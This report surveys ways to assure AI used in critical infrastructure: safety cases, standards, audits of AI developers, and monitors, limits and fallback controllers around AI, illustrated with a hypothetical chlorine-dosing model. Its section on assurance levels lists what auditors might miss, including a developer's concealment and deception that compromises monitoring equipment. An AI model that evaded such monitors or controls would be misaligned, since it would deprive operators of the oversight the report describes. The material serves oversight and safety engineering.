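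In the verification stage, people sufficiently independent of the developers must check every safety requirement with at least one test or mathematical proof. The more critical the model, the more independent they should be. A company fails if it leaves a requirement unchecked or cannot show that it kept the verification data from the developers. Results can also be inconclusive. For example, a model that predicts a car's stopping distance might be safe in all the conditions tested except three isolated ones. The testers would then need more data around those points to find out where the model becomes unsafe.

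For deployment, engineers connect the model to the plant and test it in realistic operating scenarios. They log its errors, record the test results and argue that it will keep meeting its requirements in the real system. Some requirements can only be tested at this stage. For example, a correct dose may arrive too late, and the delay depends on the computer as well as the model. A model that has passed every earlier test still fails if the plant does not meet its own safety requirements with the model in place.

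AMLAS lets a reviewer trace a hazard to a test result, but some of the steps between them remain uncertain. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that data alone cannot guarantee a safe model, and ask only for data that make one possible. Adelard thinks even this may be impossible to demonstrate, because nobody understands well enough how data and training together produce a model's behaviour. The argument therefore relies heavily on verification, and on whether anyone can run enough tests.

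### The BIG argument

Engineers use AMLAS to justify using one model in one role. Habli and colleagues, several of whom also wrote AMLAS, place it within a larger structure called the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument. Its top level is an ethical argument about who benefits from the AI, who bears the risk and whether that is fair. The ethical argument depends on a system argument about hazards, safeguards and staff, which covers conditions both within and outside the system's intended range. The system argument depends on arguments about the models. Engineers use AMLAS for a model with a specific purpose. For a general-purpose model, they argue either that it lacks a dangerous capability or that controls keep that capability from causing harm. A company that adapts a general-purpose language model to its plant may need both kinds of argument.

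A wildfire detector shows how the levels connect. A neural network on a satellite looks for fires and alerts the emergency services. A missed fire could spread, and a false alarm could draw crews away from a real one. Engineers turned these hazards into requirements to detect 95% of the active fires in the satellite's images, locate each within 200 metres and raise the alert within three hours of the fire starting. The system could raise no more false alarms than an existing service, which averaged 52 a month. A reviewer can trace each figure to a hazard. But deciding that it is acceptable to miss one fire in twenty is partly an ethical judgement, which testing cannot settle. The structure is also better developed than the evidence that it works, and Habli and colleagues say case studies on actual AI systems are urgently needed.

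### Hazard analysis for AI faults

All this work depends on a hazard analysis that can find the ways AI goes wrong. In a conventional hazard and operability study, a team applies guidewords such as "more", "less" and "other" to each component and flow in a design. At the water works, the team would use "more chlorine" to identify the hazard of overdosing and "less chlorine" to identify that of surviving pathogens. Adelard would keep this technique but have the team examine several descriptions of the system, including the tasks of its staff and the supply chain behind the model. It would also add guidewords for "pathologies", its term for unwanted AI behaviours such as bias, data drift and hallucination (false content produced by a generative model).

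"Drift" might lead the team at the water works to ask how the dose would change as the turbidity sensor aged. "Unstable" might lead them to ask whether small fluctuations in a reading could make the dose swing while the river stayed the same, since trained models can be unusually sensitive to noise. "Overtrusted" might lead them to ask whether staff would stop checking a component that had worked well all summer. These guidewords are only examples, because the industry has no agreed list. Adelard recommends research to create one, and warns that the opacity of trained models undermines any claim to have identified every hazard.

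For each pathology, the team looks for causes, such as poor data, and for symptoms that staff or equipment could notice. Some pathologies have no symptoms. For example, a language model can produce what Adelard calls "plausible yet wrong" output, which looks as fluent and confident as a correct answer. Guidewords such as "more" and "less" are little help with such errors.

Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) therefore grades an AI component by how detectable its failures are and how much they would affect safety functions. A failure is detectable if a conventional monitor or an attentive person would notice it at once or soon afterwards. An undetectable failure might go unnoticed until it began to affect other parts of the plant. If the effect on safety functions would be minor, the rating is low for detectable failures and medium for undetectable ones.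 If the effect would be significant, the ratings are medium and high. At the water works, the limiter would catch a dose outside its fixed range, but a dose slightly too low for cold, cloudy water could pass both the limiter and the analyser.

Adelard leaves the frequency of failures out of these ratings. It believes the chance that a model will fail on unfamiliar data is very difficult to estimate, and retraining can change that chance. Without frequencies, a company can use the ratings to decide where it needs the strongest evidence, but not to show that a risk is small enough.

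### The supervisor as part of the analysis

Companies often deal with undetectable failures by putting a person in charge of the AI. Adelard treats that person as another part of the system that can fail. It divides that person's job into steps: sensing that something may be wrong, confirming that there is an error, finding its cause, stopping the harm and correcting the fault. Analysts can ask what might prevent each step, such as too little time or no other source to check the AI against. Taking over from the AI is itself a hazard, because staff may not know what it has already done.

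Adelard expects people to approve all or most important AI decisions at nuclear sites. To take responsibility for these decisions, staff must be able to do the task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools. But people lose skills they no longer practise, and a company may have bought the AI to employ less skilled staff. Evidence that staff can catch errors may therefore become out of date even if the model never changes. Adelard also warns that the person in the loop can become a "liability sink", blamed for errors that nobody could reasonably have expected them to notice.

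### What the standards cover

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical and programmable safety systems, was written with conventional software in mind. Engineers choose a safety integrity level for each safety function and use development techniques suited to that level. Testers, for example, concentrate on boundary values, where a program switches from one behaviour to another, because they can predict how it behaves between them.

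These techniques fit trained models badly. A model lacks traceable code, its errors can lie far from any boundary, and training it on the same data in a different order can change its behaviour. Some conventional methods remain useful. Static analysis, for example, which examines a program without running it, can show that the software around the model will not crash, but it cannot show that the model will choose the right dose.

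Nuclear plants have their own standards for control systems, including IEC 61513 for whole systems and IEC 60880 for software that performs the most important safety functions. In the UK, a company must show both that it developed a computer-based system to an excellent standard and that independent examiners found the system fit for purpose. Adelard expects AI to meet the same two tests but sees difficulties with each. Excellent development is hard to show because there is no settled good practice for AI, and independent examiners can often do little more than feed a model inputs and look at the outputs.

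Standards bodies have begun to address AI directly. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), technical report TR 5469, covers AI that performs a safety function, conventional equipment that keeps an AI-controlled machine safe, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. It describes risks and available methods but sets no requirements.

Its successor, TS 22440, will have three parts. Part 1 contains requirements for engineers to use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN. It will therefore add to IEC 61508 rather than replace it. Part 2 offers guidance on the same subjects, according to ISO/IEC's proposal for it, also titled *Artificial intelligence*. ISO/IEC say the series includes details specific to machine learning and some general material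 on how security threats can affect safety. Part 3 gives examples, and was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the listing for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

The car industry has a more specific document, ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024. It covers dangerous behaviour caused by inadequate AI outputs, systematic errors or random hardware faults, and describes properties that a manufacturer can use to argue that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. ISO's draft relates it to ISO 26262, the established standard for the safety of vehicle electronics. Adelard finds the document's principles useful for nuclear plants, although the document does not apply to them. The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a UK professional body, recommends in its guidance on AI in functional safety that companies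 justify such AI with an assurance case, a broader term for the kind of argument found in a safety case.

| Standard or guidance | Object examined | Evidence required | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Electrical and programmable safety functions | Development records and tests suited to the safety integrity level | Its software techniques assume deliberately written code |
| IEC 61513 and IEC 60880 | Nuclear control systems and their software | Records of controlled development and of checks on the result | They make similar assumptions about software |
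| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in, around or used to design safety functions | None, since it only describes methods | It sets no requirements |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | The same uses of AI | Evidence that the system meets Part 1, alongside other safety standards | Part 3 was still a draft in April 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI elements in road vehicles | Support for a claim that there is no unreasonable risk | It excludes the development of AI outside the vehicle |
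| IET guidance | AI in safety functions | An assurance case | It is only guidance |

Management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 have a different object, the way a company governs its AI.

In its route map for the Office for Nuclear Regulation, Adelard judges that AI standards are currently "not mature enough to provide a solid foundation" for assessing systems that contain AI. It also criticises the many published lists of principles, such as transparency and accountability, because they rarely explain how to apply the principles to an actual system. Adelard proposes turning each principle into claims and identifying the evidence that would support them. Without that work, a regulator has little to check when a company says it has followed the principles.

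### Explanations as evidence

A reviewer might accept a model more readily if she could see why it chose a particular dose. Some explainability methods rank the inputs by their influence on the output. Others look for a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. Habli and colleagues would judge such explanations by the philosopher Paul Grice's four rules for cooperative conversation, which require a statement to be sufficiently informative, truthful, relevant and clear.

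Adelard concludes that current AI cannot give a meaningful explanation of why it produced a particular output. It argues that an explanation should accompany advice only if it is correct and the staff can understand it, and that present methods do not meet that standard. It also asks whether the step-by-step reasoning that some language models write out reveals the real basis of an answer or just provides a record that people can follow. Finally, it warns against treating a model's confidence score as the probability that the model is right.

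Explanations can help engineers find faults in a model. Adelard describes how a model intended to detect abnormalities in medical scans might learn to recognise the hospital name printed on them, if most of the positive examples came from one hospital. A method that highlighted the influential parts of the image could expose this. However, highlighting the right part of the scan would be only weak evidence that the model would work for the next patient. Explanations are therefore more useful for finding defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a safety claim, than for supporting the claim. Where people must understand the reasoning, a company can choose a simpler model such as a decision tree, a branching series of questions that a reviewer can follow, though it may perform less well.

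### Mathematical proofs about neural networks

Formal verification can give much stronger evidence than an explanation. Engineers use it to prove that a model has a stated property for every input in a region, including all those that nobody has tested. One common property is local robustness. For an input x and a small distance ε, they try to prove that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

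where f(x) is the class that the model assigns to x. In words, no change of size ε or less can alter the model's answer. If the property does not hold, the method will typically produce a counterexample, which developers can use to improve the model.

The proof covers only inputs within a set distance of one input, and that distance may mean little in practice. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a guarantee against changes of less than 0.06 in the pixel values of a photograph does little to show how a model will perform in rain. Habli and colleagues describe a more practical approach, in which engineers add haze or blur to an image, or reduce its contrast, until the model fails. When researchers compared several image classifiers this way, a different one became the most reliable as the haze thickened. A company that chose the best model on clear images could therefore have picked the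 wrong one for a hazy day.

Proofs are more informative when a model has few inputs, each with a clear physical meaning. Researchers have verified that a neural network advising uncrewed aircraft on collision avoidance gives no inconsistent alerts within its alerting regions. The chlorine model has only three inputs, so it is more like this network than like an image classifier. Engineers might be able to prove that it never requests less than a certain dose when the water is colder than 5°C and cloudier than some limit. They would need to specify only this minimum dose, not the correct dose for every condition.

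Such a proof would rule out a dangerous jump between two tested points, but it would not show that the minimum dose kills the pathogens or that the turbidity sensor reads correctly. It would also apply to only one version of the model, so the company would have to repeat it after each retraining. A conventional limiter that enforced the same minimum in cold, cloudy water would protect consumers from the same error, even after the company retrained the model.

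## The case for audit: independent checking against set criteria

Most of the evidence in a safety case comes from the company that wants to run the plant, or from consultants it has hired. Supporters of audit see this as the method's weak point and want someone with no stake in the answer to check the company's claims, as in a financial audit. Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 required directors to give investors audited accounts, as Mökander recounts in *Auditing of AI* (2023). Shareholders needed a way to hold the professional managers of large companies to account. A town's residents are in a similar position if their water company lets a trained model set the chlorine dose.

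### How a financial audit works

When a company's managers draw up its accounts, they make claims that auditors call assertions. If the accounts list £2 million of stock, the managers are asserting that the stock exists, that the company owns it, that nothing is missing from the list and that £2 million is the right value. The auditor can test each assertion separately, for example by counting boxes in a warehouse or comparing the value with recent invoices.

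The right value depends on accounting rules, such as the International Financial Reporting Standards. These rules are the criteria and exist before the audit begins. Two competent auditors with the same records should therefore reach much the same answer, and investors can compare one company's profit with another's.

Auditors set a threshold, called materiality, above which errors could change the decisions of someone relying on the accounts, and they do not look for every error below it. A common starting point is 5% of the year's profit before tax. In a company that makes £10 million before tax, the auditor would look for errors that add up to £500,000 or more.

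The next step is to work out where a material error is most likely. Auditing textbooks use a simple formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that the auditor approves accounts containing a material error. Inherent risk is the chance that such an error arises, control risk is the chance that the company's own checks miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it too. The auditor can change only detection risk. If she will accept an audit risk of 5%, and estimates inherent risk at 80% and control risk at 50%, her detection risk can be no more than 12.5%, since 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.05. Many auditors use "high" and "low" instead of figures, but they reason the same way and do more testing where a company's controls are weak.

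A control is a check built into the company's routine, such as a rule that a second manager must approve every payment above £10,000. To test it, the auditor picks some of these payments at random and looks for the second signature. If she finds it on all of 59 payments, she can be 95% confident that managers skipped the check less than 5% of the time. If they had skipped it 5% of the time, the chance of finding the signature on all 59 would be 0.95⁵⁹, which is just under 0.05. She also samples figures in the accounts and traces them back to invoices and bank records.

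Finally, the auditor gives an opinion. The opinion is clean if the auditor finds the accounts fair in all material respects, qualified if the auditor names an exception, and adverse if the auditor rejects the accounts. An auditor who could not get enough evidence declines to give an opinion.

A full audit provides "reasonable assurance", a high level of confidence but not certainty. A company can also pay less for "limited assurance", in which the accountant mostly asks questions and looks for odd patterns in the figures. She reports only that nothing came to her attention to suggest the accounts are wrong. Readers often miss such distinctions, and many people think a clean audit rules out fraud, which auditors do not promise.

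### Who checks the auditors

An auditor's opinion would be worth little if she could write her own rules or stood to lose her income by reporting bad news. *Financial Assurance* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability by the US government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes the institutions that guard against this. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private non-profit body overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission, writes the accounting rules. Another non-profit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, registers the firms that audit listed companies, sets auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and can punish them.

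Congress created the oversight board in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). The law that created the board also limited the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. Investors who lose money can sometimes sue a negligent audit firm.

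NTIA drew several ideas for AI from this system, based on public comments. One was an oversight board that would train AI auditors, assess their qualifications and rule on conflicts of interest. Another was to require listed companies to assess their own controls over AI every year and have an auditor attest to that assessment, as they already do for financial reporting. Commenters also wanted auditors to disclose their methods and terms of engagement, because "AI audit" can mean many things. Some called for a federal regulator to oversee AI standards across all sectors.

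The accounting firm PwC, which has a commercial interest in audits, told NTIA that policymakers should treat financial reporting as the "gold standard". NTIA itself judged the financial reporting system relatively effective but acknowledged that it has critics. NTIA's report is now mainly of historical interest, since it appeared under President Biden, whose successor revoked his main order on AI in January 2025.

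### Carrying the method over to AI

Accountants already use the International Standard on Assurance Engagements 3000 (ISAE 3000) to check things other than accounts, such as companies' sustainability reports. An engagement involves the company, an independent practitioner and the people who will rely on the result. The practitioner gathers evidence on whether the subject meets set criteria, and gives a conclusion with either reasonable or limited assurance.

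| Part of a financial audit | Counterpart for AI in a plant | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Assertions | The company's written claims, such as that it tested every version of the model before use | Well, if the claims are specific |
| Criteria | A management standard, a regulator's rules or criteria the company publishes | Partly, because few criteria state how reliable a model must be |
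| Materiality | A failing serious enough to change what a regulator or customer would do | Poorly, because there is no common unit like money |
| Tests of controls | Checks on retraining, calibration and responses to alarms | Well |
| Sampling | A selection of past alarms, doses or model versions | Well for the past, but not for conditions that have yet to occur |
| Opinion | A conclusion with reasonable or limited assurance | Well, if readers understand what it covers |

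Criteria are the main difficulty. Under ISAE 3000 they must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, or the practitioner should refuse the work. A company's claim that it "uses AI responsibly" would fail, because two practitioners could examine the same evidence and disagree. A claim that it tested each new version of its dosing model on storm records before installing it would pass. However, the company may write the criteria itself as long as readers can see them, so it could choose ones it is sure to meet. Only the practitioner's judgement would prevent this.

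### Certification to ISO/IEC 42001

A company can instead use ready-made criteria. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system. ISO (2025) defines this as the connected parts of an organisation that set its AI policies and objectives, and the processes for achieving them. The requirements cover leadership, risk management, operational controls and performance evaluation, according to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*. The standard applies to organisations that use AI as well as those that build it, so a water company can seek a certificate.

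The certifiers themselves follow a general standard for management system audits, ISO/IEC 17021-1, and, since July 2025, an additional one for AI, ISO/IEC 42006. NABCB, India's accreditation board for certifiers, reproduces clauses from both in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist for certifiers who want its approval.

The company first draws up a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it has adopted and defines the scope of the certificate. The certifier must ensure that this scope covers all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. It then conducts a two-stage initial audit, returns at least once a year to check that the system still works, and repeats the full audit in the third year. If a company does the same thing at several sites, the certifier may visit only a sample. LRQA, which sells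 such audits, describes in its *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* a visit that usually lasts two days and includes a review with top management.

The independence rules resemble those in finance. A certifier may not advise its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and may not carry out their internal audits. If it has done a company's internal audits, it should normally wait two years before certifying that company. During an audit it may point out room for improvement but may not recommend a specific solution. It must also have insurance or an equivalent that reflects its clients' turnover and covers failings in how a client manages AI, but not product liability.

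Auditors need a university-level education, four years' practical experience in information technology or data protection, and at least one year's work related to AI. They must also complete 24 hours of audit training and have some supervised auditing experience. Each member of the team must know the general processes and risks of the client's industry, and the team as a whole must be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed. These requirements do not include experience in safety engineering, so a team could meet them without anyone who had analysed the hazards of a water works.

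The certificate must state that it does not authorise the company to label a product, process or service, and the audit behind it is not a check of legal compliance. A body that certifies AI products can use the certificate as one piece of evidence, to avoid repeating tests. For the water works, the certificate would show that the company manages its AI in an orderly way, but not that the dosing model chooses safe doses.

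Companies can already buy these certificates. UKAS, which accredits certifiers in the UK, has completed its pilot for ISO/IEC 42001 and is taking applications. The standards company BSI (2026) announced that it had accreditation from the American, British and Dutch bodies by March 2026. Accreditation bodies oversee certifiers in some of the ways the oversight board oversees US auditors, but certification is voluntary unless a regulator or customer demands it.

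### Why audit appeals for infrastructure

Bloomfield and Rushby blame the Boeing 737 MAX crashes on a hazard the designers had not dealt with. Brundage and colleagues emphasise that Boeing had largely been checking itself. The US regulator had delegated so much authority that the company certified 96% of the aircraft's parts. In internal surveys of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator, 39% reported "undue pressure" from managers and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. The two explanations are compatible. Better analysis might have found the flaw, but managers can overrule their own engineers more easily than they can overrule an outsider.

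Auditors also look at parts of an organisation that technical tests do not reach. Most accidents with engineered systems come from flawed requirements or mistakes in handling rather than broken components, according to research that Mökander cites. The IAEA found that the 1986 Chernobyl disaster resulted from the reactor's design and "a remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules". An auditor who interviews the night shift might learn that staff routinely silence an alarm, which testing the model would not reveal.

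Safety auditing developed separately from accounting, beginning in the factories of nineteenth-century Britain, where workers' unions demanded protection from injury. Safety auditors check that a business follows its own policies and meets legal requirements for keeping the risk of major accidents low. They use checklists, interviews and inspections, and one of their main aims is to assess how seriously the organisation takes safety. Mökander also notes that safety audits can turn into box-ticking that gives false comfort, and that auditors often struggle to get evidence because they depend on the company's cooperation.

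For AI in a waterworks, the safety audit is arguably a closer precedent than the financial audit, because it deals with physical harm. Safety auditors are also more like engineers than financial auditors are, since a good safety auditor has to understand hazards. But much of what certifiers now offer for AI comes from management system auditing, where practitioners more often have a background in information technology.

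Audit can also make companies easier to compare. A safety case covers one plant and takes an expert a long time to read. If every company reported against the same criteria, a regulator responsible for hundreds of small water companies could see which ones had fallen behind. Auditors who visit many companies can also spread good practice between them. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are less comparable than they might seem, because companies can define different scopes and adopt different controls.

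Audit should also be cheaper for small operators. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) bases audit time partly on the number of people involved in the AI's life cycle, so an operator with three people looking after one model should need fewer auditor days than a national grid company. ONR's workshops on nuclear AI, by contrast, needed a large team of specialists. However, much of the saving comes from examining less, since an auditor may spend an afternoon confirming that a hazard analysis exists rather than repeating it.

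### Boards to keep the criteria up to date

Criteria for AI can go out of date quickly. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue that fixed auditing standards are actively harmful. In less than a year, ChatGPT moved to a new underlying model, began to accept images and gained an image generator, so a standard written for the original product would soon have missed most of what mattered. Fixed limits also give companies a reason to go right up to them. Once a test is public, its questions can end up in a model's training data.

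Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent board, representing industry, regulators and the public, that would keep revising the methods and standards. The model is again accounting, whose standards board issues guidance whenever companies face a new kind of problem. The proposed board would rely on broad principles, supported by some minimum rules, and set up working groups for particular uses of AI. An AI tool that designs car parts, for instance, should meet a higher standard than one that designs objects for a game.

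They also want auditors to examine how a company develops its AI as well as the finished product, because some faults can't be seen in a finished model. They separate finding facts from setting requirements. In a financial audit, a company found to owe more than it owns may be insolvent, but it has not "failed" the audit. Regulators and the public decide what to do about the facts.

Manheim and colleagues think the auditor should report a safety failure even if the company has since corrected it, because the failure is evidence of how the company works. This is stricter than the approach of Brundage and colleagues, who expect companies to fix some problems before the auditor publishes. The stricter approach seems better for infrastructure. If a water company corrected its alarm procedure only when the auditor arrived, residents have some reason to doubt its other procedures.

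A board would still need government backing. The US accounting board has influence because the Securities and Exchange Commission recognises its rules. An AI board without such backing could publish excellent standards that companies ignored. Manheim and colleagues concede that a board would not by itself stop industry from capturing the process.

### Four levels of assurance for AI developers

Brundage and colleagues offer the most detailed plan for auditing "frontier" AI developers, those whose general-purpose models are no more than a year behind the best. Private auditors, overseen by a public body, would examine a company's models, its computing hardware and how it makes safety decisions. The plan relies on private auditors because governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts.

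The plan covers the whole company because an auditor who examines only one part can misjudge the overall risk. She might test the best-behaved model and miss a riskier one used internally, or test settings that the company later changes. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together, and a company may protect its public product well but its research computers poorly. Engineers make a similar argument for analysing the whole plant, though they draw the boundary around the hazard, while Brundage and colleagues draw it around the company.

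They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust:

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor can see | What she can detect | What she can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | The outputs of several versions of one system, some internal documents and key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
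| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's inner workings, safety cases, decision records and staff from several departments | Negligence; selective reporting of good test results | Problems in areas she did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, detailed logs and any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that also compromises the monitoring equipment |
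| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They count the research organisation METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. Writing in January, they thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, but considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. The paper's cost figures are rough estimates, and several of its many authors work for organisations that test or certify AI.

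The levels could be useful outside their original setting because they require an auditor to state what she has not ruled out. But the plan does not cover companies that only use AI, which leaves out most utilities. The chlorine works trained its own small model, so it has no frontier developer to audit. A nuclear plant that uses a language model to search documents does depend on such a developer, and Brundage and colleagues think an audit of a company like this would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the model. Even the lowest level would cost more than many small water companies could justify.

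### Internal auditors

A company can also employ its own auditors, who report to the board so that the managers whose work they check cannot easily silence them. In finance, managers, internal auditors and external auditors form "three lines of defence". Gomez, Buick and colleagues apply the idea to AI developers in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025). They note that a code of practice under the EU's AI Act calls for developers to make someone responsible for assuring the board that they manage severe risks adequately.

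Gomez and colleagues compare three things that internal auditors could examine. Audits of a model's behaviour give the most direct evidence of danger, but they are expensive, need rare specialists and go out of date fastest. Audits of the surrounding systems, such as access controls and incident response, stay current longer and use skills that many IT auditors already have. Audits of governance, such as who can stop a release, are the cheapest and stay current longest, but are furthest from the model. Gomez and colleagues favour combining all three under an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. An annual cycle alone would be too slow for developers that release a major model about every 110 days.

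Internal auditors can see more than outsiders because they work in the organisation all year and pose less risk of leaking secrets. Many utilities already have them, since internal audit is standard in listed companies and public bodies. But they cannot give the public much assurance by themselves. Manheim and colleagues call it "farcical" to imagine a business refusing an external audit because it had checked its own books.

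### An audit of the chlorine works

Suppose the company that runs the hypothetical water works claims that, over the past year, it tested every version of the dosing model before installing it, calibrated the chlorine analyser every month, and responded to every alarm within 20 minutes. An outside auditor agrees to give reasonable assurance on these claims.

The auditor starts by asking where the claims are most likely to be false. Retraining worries her because the engineer who retrains the model also signs off the tests. She compares the version installed on the plant computer with the test records, checks the dates and asks who could have installed a version without approval. She inspects all 12 calibration certificates. She also watches a night shift and asks staff what they do when an alarm goes off while they are busy.

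She takes a random sample of 59 of the year's 400 alarms and finds that staff answered all 59 in time. By the calculation used for payments, she can be 95% confident that they answered fewer than 5% of the year's alarms late. But only six alarms came during storms, and her sample had nearly a 40% chance of including none of them. Those six matter most, so she checks every one. She could usually rank the items in a set of accounts by their value in pounds, but to see which alarms are material she needs to know enough about water treatment.

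The auditor could report that the company's three claims are correct in all material respects for that year, and name any exception, such as a version that ran for nine days before anyone tested it. She could not report that the model will set safe doses next winter, or that the three claims are enough to keep the water safe. The company could have calibrated its analyser perfectly and answered every alarm without noticing that a normal chlorine reading can be misleading in a storm. She would be obliged to look for that problem only if the criteria required her to assess the hazard analysis.

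### Can anyone audit the future?

Critics object that accounts and trained models are too different for the analogy to hold. A year's accounts rest on a finite set of records, which an auditor with unlimited time could check in full, and on rules that the profession has debated for decades. The dosing model will receive combinations of flow, turbidity and temperature that no one has recorded, and no document states the correct dose for each. If the company retrains the model, last year's records describe a model that is no longer in use.

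Supporters can reply that auditors already assess claims about the future. A bank's accounts include an estimate of how many loans will go unpaid, and auditors must consider whether a company can stay in business for at least another year. They check whether the managers used sound data, a reasonable method and defensible assumptions, but do not try to predict the outcome themselves. An auditor could treat a claim about the model's reliability in the same way, by checking where the test data came from and whether the developers had already seen them. The comparison is weak, though, because a bank can draw on thousands of similar loans and many years of defaults, while the water company may have records of only two or three severe storms.

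Brundage and colleagues would also have an auditor list the assumptions behind her conclusion, which would lapse when any of them stopped being true. She might review governance once a year and the model after each retraining, and rely on automatic monitoring for anything that changes daily. At the water works, her conclusion could lapse whenever the company installed a new version or the river became cloudier than it had been in any test. This deals with much of the problem of change, provided someone has identified the conditions that matter.

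The lack of agreed criteria is a harder objection to answer. A standards board could develop them over time, as accountants did, but criteria written for all waterworks would probably miss the particular hazards of one river and one treatment process. Some supporters of audit accept this and would have the company set out those hazards in a safety case, which the auditor would examine.

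## The case for assuring the surrounding system instead of the AI

A safety case and an audit can both depend on evidence that the model is usually right. Some engineers would reduce that dependence by designing the plant so that the model can be wrong without hurting anyone. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, make this argument most directly in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, written for the European safety and reliability conference ESREL. They argue that a company can use AI to control a dangerous plant without showing that the AI itself is safe, provided it uses the AI safely.

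Proponents of assuring the surrounding system argue that testing a model from the outside cannot give enough confidence for a critical use, so engineers would have to restrict the AI. They could use only kinds of AI simple enough to analyse, constrain the training with rules, or check each output against rules before the plant acts on it. Each option sacrifices some of the ability that made AI attractive. An output check, for example, would reject a control action that broke its rules even if that action was better. A company could spend heavily on assurance and get a controller little better than its old one.

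Winther and Fredriksen would therefore ask what the company wants the AI for, which is usually something other than safety. In their simplified example, a car has adaptive cruise control, blind-spot warnings, lane assist and collision avoidance. They count only lane assist and collision avoidance as safety functions. AI can run the cruise control, because collision avoidance still protects the passengers if the AI makes a mistake. Conventional technology can provide the two safety functions, with a cable under the road to keep the car in its lane and radar with simple programmed rules to avoid collisions. Nuclear plants and railways already have a separate safety layer of this kind. A trip system shuts down the reactor, and a signalling system sets its signals to "stop" when it detects a fault.

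With such a layer, a bad decision by the AI stops the train or the reactor but does not cause an accident. Winther and Fredriksen call this a reliability problem, which usually needs much less rigorous evidence than a safety problem. Their car example is the least convincing, since few countries will lay cable under every road. They accept that AI may be the only realistic option for autonomous driving. The argument is stronger for a reactor or a waterworks, where a few measurable quantities describe most dangerous states.

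Bloomfield and Rushby draw the same distinction and want policymakers to encourage or require external monitoring, partitions between components and fail-safe mechanisms, particularly in high-risk uses.

### Three claims about failure

Similarly, Adelard expects a company to justify the whole system, not just the AI component. Each of Adelard's three claims about the AI's failures needs different evidence.

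The claim that the plant tolerates the AI's failures may hold for a model that only looks for patterns in maintenance logs, although staff might act on a false pattern. It may also hold for a model whose outputs have fixed bounds, such as one controlling a valve that cannot let through more than a certain flow. The company must then show that every combination of outputs within those bounds is safe. Adelard points out that a random number generator could pass the same test, so showing that the AI is harmless is not enough to justify using it.

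If the company relies on other equipment or people to prevent the hazard, they must detect the AI's error and bring the plant to a safe state in time. Most of the designs below are meant to support the claim that this will happen.

Finally, the company can claim that the AI removes a greater risk than it adds. A robot might do a job that would otherwise expose a worker to radiation. But if a crew might have to go in and recover the robot after a breakdown, their exposure would count as a risk the robot adds. Replacing one large vehicle with several small autonomous ones makes each crash less serious, but a shared fault could make them all crash. To compare the risks, the company needs some idea of how often the AI will fail, and Adelard thinks this figure is the hardest to justify.

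### Limits, monitors and fallbacks

The simplest safeguard is a fixed limit, like the one on the chlorine dose at the hypothetical water works. Engineers can set it without knowing anything about the model, but a dose within the limit may still be wrong for the water in the pipe that day.

Adelard distinguishes monitors that check the AI's inputs and surroundings, its internal state, or its outputs. Monitors of the internal state are the hardest to trust because they usually rely on numbers the AI produces. Input monitors work well for a temperature reading but badly for an image, and Adelard advises against relying heavily on any monitor to recognise unfamiliar data. Sometimes the company can change the surroundings instead, for example by installing lights so that a camera never has to work in the dark. Similarly, the switch that closes the river intake during a storm keeps the chlorine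 model from having to handle storm water.

Winther and Fredriksen prefer to monitor the plant itself. This gives the AI the most freedom, since many plants change slowly enough for a monitor to observe the effects of the AI's decision before intervening. Winther and Fredriksen also describe two ways of adding AI to an existing plant.

In one design, engineers add an AI and a monitor to a plant that already has an independent safety function, such as a reactor trip, and a conventional controller that works fairly well. On each cycle of the control loop, the monitor reads the state of the plant and gives control of the next cycle to either the AI or the conventional controller. The safety function is unchanged, so the company only has to show that the AI and the monitor cannot interfere with it. The conventional controller is there to stop the AI from tripping the plant too often.

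In the other design, the plant has no separate safety function, and the monitor and the old controller must keep it safe between them. The company then has to prove three things:

1. The monitor will detect that the plant has left its set bounds, and hand over control, before the plant becomes unsafe.
2. The old controller can keep the plant safe from the state in which it takes over.
3. Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail.

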